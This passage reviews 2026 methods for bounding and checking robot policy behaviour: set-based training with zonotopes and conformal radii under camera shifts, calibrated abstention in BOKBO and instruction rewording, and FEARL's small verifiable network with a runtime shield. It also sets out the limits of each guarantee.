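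A robot's camera can shift slightly after installation, for instance because its mount loosens or warms up. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much such a shift changes the commands a policy sends to a robot arm.

Huang and colleagues apply set-based analysis only to the last part of the policy, a small network that turns 32 numbers into a sequence of ten commands. ResNet18, a standard image network, turns each of two camera images into features, and a further layer compresses these into the 32 numbers. Both stay frozen and are left out of the analysis. To find out how large a set to use, Huang and colleagues shifted the camera by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in each direction and recorded how much the 32 numbers changed. In 95 percent of cases, no number changed by more than 0.24.

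The analysis passes a box of this size through the small network as a *zonotope*, a set of the form

$$\{\,c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_k \le 1\,\}.$$

The centre is *c*, and each column of *G* is a direction in which the set extends. The same coefficients β run through the whole calculation, so the zonotope records which changes belong together, much as linear relaxation does. Training then makes the resulting set of commands smaller:

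$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\max(0,\; \rho - r)$$

The first term rewards copying the demonstrations. The second penalises the command set's computed width ρ, relative to the size of the command, when it exceeds a target *r*. The weight λ grows while the set is too wide.

The final guarantee comes from conformal prediction. For each of 200 starting arrangements, Huang and colleagues drew one random camera shift and recorded the largest change in any arm command across 16 stored situations. Their bound for 99 percent coverage, which they call the reachable-action radius, is the second-largest of these 200 values. The table shows the results for one LIBERO-10 task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer. The last column compares the computed width of the command set with the largest change that a deliberate search found inside the same box.

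| Training method | Radius, median of three training runs | Computed width relative to largest change found |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.191 | 933 times |
| Same commands for shifted and unshifted views | 0.201 | 935 times |
| Worst-case training | 0.138 | 1,224 times |
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 16 times |

Set-based training therefore made the policy less sensitive to camera shifts and much easier to analyse. The computed widths are still 15 to 32 times the radius, so the set-based bound alone would have little practical use. The bound also starts from the 32 numbers, not from the camera. In the tests, those numbers stayed inside the box under camera shifts for 76 to 100 percent of starting arrangements, depending on the training run.

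Calculating the radius requires only running the policy, so a team could do it for a policy with billions of weights. Set-based training, however, is limited by network size. Huang and colleagues had to replace smooth activations with ReLU and layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make even their small network easier to analyse. When they used all 1,024 features instead of compressing them to 32 numbers, the best policy succeeded in only about half its runs, and stricter width targets reduced success to zero.

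A policy that ignored its camera would have a radius of zero, so a small radius isn't always a good sign. On a task of putting soup and sauce in a basket, set-based training reduced the radius from 0.132 to 0.048, but success with an unshifted camera fell from 60 to 30 percent. Huang and colleagues therefore require at least 85 percent success both with and without camera shifts. Only three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks met this standard after set-based training, and one did after ordinary training on altered images.

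The guarantee covers only the change in commands for a random start and a random shift within the stated limits, not the run that follows. The 16 situations come from runs with an unshifted camera, and after a few altered commands the arm may reach positions that don't occur in those runs. The command given with an unshifted camera may also be wrong. Turning the radius into a safety claim would require a model of how the arm and the objects move, and a radius that also holds in the situations the altered commands lead to.

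### Policies that decline to act

Some methods treat the large policy as a black box and control only whether the robot carries out the actions the policy outputs, so the policy's size hardly matters.

Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, apply this to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA policy. In each situation they generate several candidate action sequences, typically eight, and select the best. A small extra network estimates the risk, and the robot acts only if the estimate is below a threshold. They choose the threshold on *n* calibration decisions so that

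$$\frac{\text{decisions that are both executed and unsafe}}{n} \;\le\; \varepsilon - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With ε set to 5 percent, the robot declined to act in 22 percent of simulated decisions. Abstaining lowered the unsafe share of executed actions from 8.6 percent to a median of 2.7 percent. That share stayed within the 5 percent target in 86 percent of random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets.

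Their theorem states that at most 5 percent of the *executed* actions are unsafe, but the rule above limits unsafe actions to 5 percent of *all* decisions. If the robot executes 78 percent of its decisions, the rule allows up to 6.4 percent of executed actions to be unsafe. If it executed only 20 percent, the rule would allow up to 25 percent. The measured 2.7 percent is encouraging, but the calibration rule doesn't guarantee the theorem's 5 percent limit.

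Also, "unsafe" here means only that the contact force exceeds a limit. With a limit of 50 newtons for every object, 45 percent of actions counted as unsafe, and so did most expert demonstrations with the butter. Singh and colleagues then set a separate limit for each object, slightly above the forces in nearly all its expert demonstrations, which produced the 8.6 percent. For the butter, this limit is 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kilograms. Because the limits come from expert demonstrations, we can use them to check whether the robot is rougher than the experts but not whether it could injure someone.

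A task takes many decisions, so a limit on the risk of each one gives only a weak guarantee for the whole run. If 5 percent of executed actions are unsafe, independently of each other, a run of 20 actions has a 64 percent chance of including at least one unsafe action. The method also does not specify what the robot should do after it declines to act, which matters if it is holding something over a person. Calibration carries over poorly to some new conditions. When Singh and colleagues varied the candidate actions more strongly than in calibration, 8.7 percent of executed actions were unsafe. They ran all their tests in simulation.

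Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, use abstention to avoid harmful changes to a robot's instructions. Their policy, π₀.₅, stays frozen, and a second model rewords its instructions as the task proceeds. In familiar settings, this improved performance by 24.7 percent in simulation and 65 percent on a real arm. But rewording can make the robot perform worse, so a predictor estimates from the first image whether it will help. The system keeps the original instruction unless the estimate exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that, when rewording would do harm, the system rewords with probability at most α.

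This guarantee doesn't limit the share of rewordings that do harm. Suppose rewording would harm 50 of 100 tasks and α is 10 percent. The system may then reword the instructions for 5 of those 50. If it also rewords them for 10 of the other 50, a third of its rewordings (5 of 15) do harm. Harm here means a lower success rate than with the original instruction, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the robot knocking over a glass if it would have done so under that instruction.

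### A small network that makes the final choice

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) changes the design of the policy so that a small network chooses the action instead of the large one. In this system, called FEARL, the large network turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers *z*, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 nodes, takes *z* and the readings *s* of a simple safety sensor and picks the action. For an indoor robot, the sensor is a laser scanner with 11 rays, and the robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward.

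A safety rule says that certain actions are forbidden when the sensor readings lie in a region *R*, for example when something is directly ahead:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action}(s, z) \notin \text{Forbidden}(R) \quad \text{for every allowed } z$$

The rule has to hold for any values the large network puts into the list, even if its interpretation of the scene is completely wrong, so the analysis never has to examine the network's internals. In one version, the large network is SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, and the list has 16 numbers.

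Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe to search for inputs where the small network obeys the rules. For the SmolVLA version, the tool certified 91.2 percent of the input volume in 45 minutes. During operation, a program called a shield checks the actions for the remaining inputs and replaces forbidden ones. In simulation, the shield reduced the share of runs with a violation from 2.7 percent to zero. It replaced only 1.1 percent of the actions, but the success rate fell from 80 to 68 percent. The success rates of the other three versions fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

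They also tested a variant on a real robot that navigates by laser scanner and written instructions. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and five in 18 runs without it, and reached its goal 11 times in each set. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

ε-ProVe establishes less than a guarantee "for every allowed *z*". In simulation, its certificate is meant to show with 99.99 percent confidence that the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume. Corsi and colleagues bound violations during operation by multiplying this 0.5 percent by the certified share of the volume and by the highest density with which the policy visits any part of the input space. With 27 inputs, this density can be very high. If a policy keeps to half the range of each of eight inputs, it visits that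 part at least 256 times as densely as the average, and the bound already exceeds 100 percent.

The shield could close this gap by checking every action, including those in the certified region. With three possible actions and a rule about distances, that should take little computation. Certification in advance saves more time when the check is slow, as it can be with continuous commands and many constraints. Developers can also use it to see, before the robot moves, where the shield may have to intervene.

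A rule about forbidden actions prevents collisions throughout a run only if obeying it at each step always leaves the robot able to keep obeying it without a collision. This indoor robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per step and can turn on the spot. If it were round, the obstacles stood still and the scanner missed nothing, it could avoid every collision by never driving forward when something lies in the path of its next step. But the scanner's 11 rays, spread evenly over 180 degrees, are 31 centimetres apart at a distance of 1 metre, so a table leg can stand between them, and people move. A household robot also needs some rules that can't be checked with the laser alone. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass that the robot shouldn't place near the edge of a table. The robot needs its camera to recognise the glass, so a proof that it obeys this rule would again have to deal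 with images.
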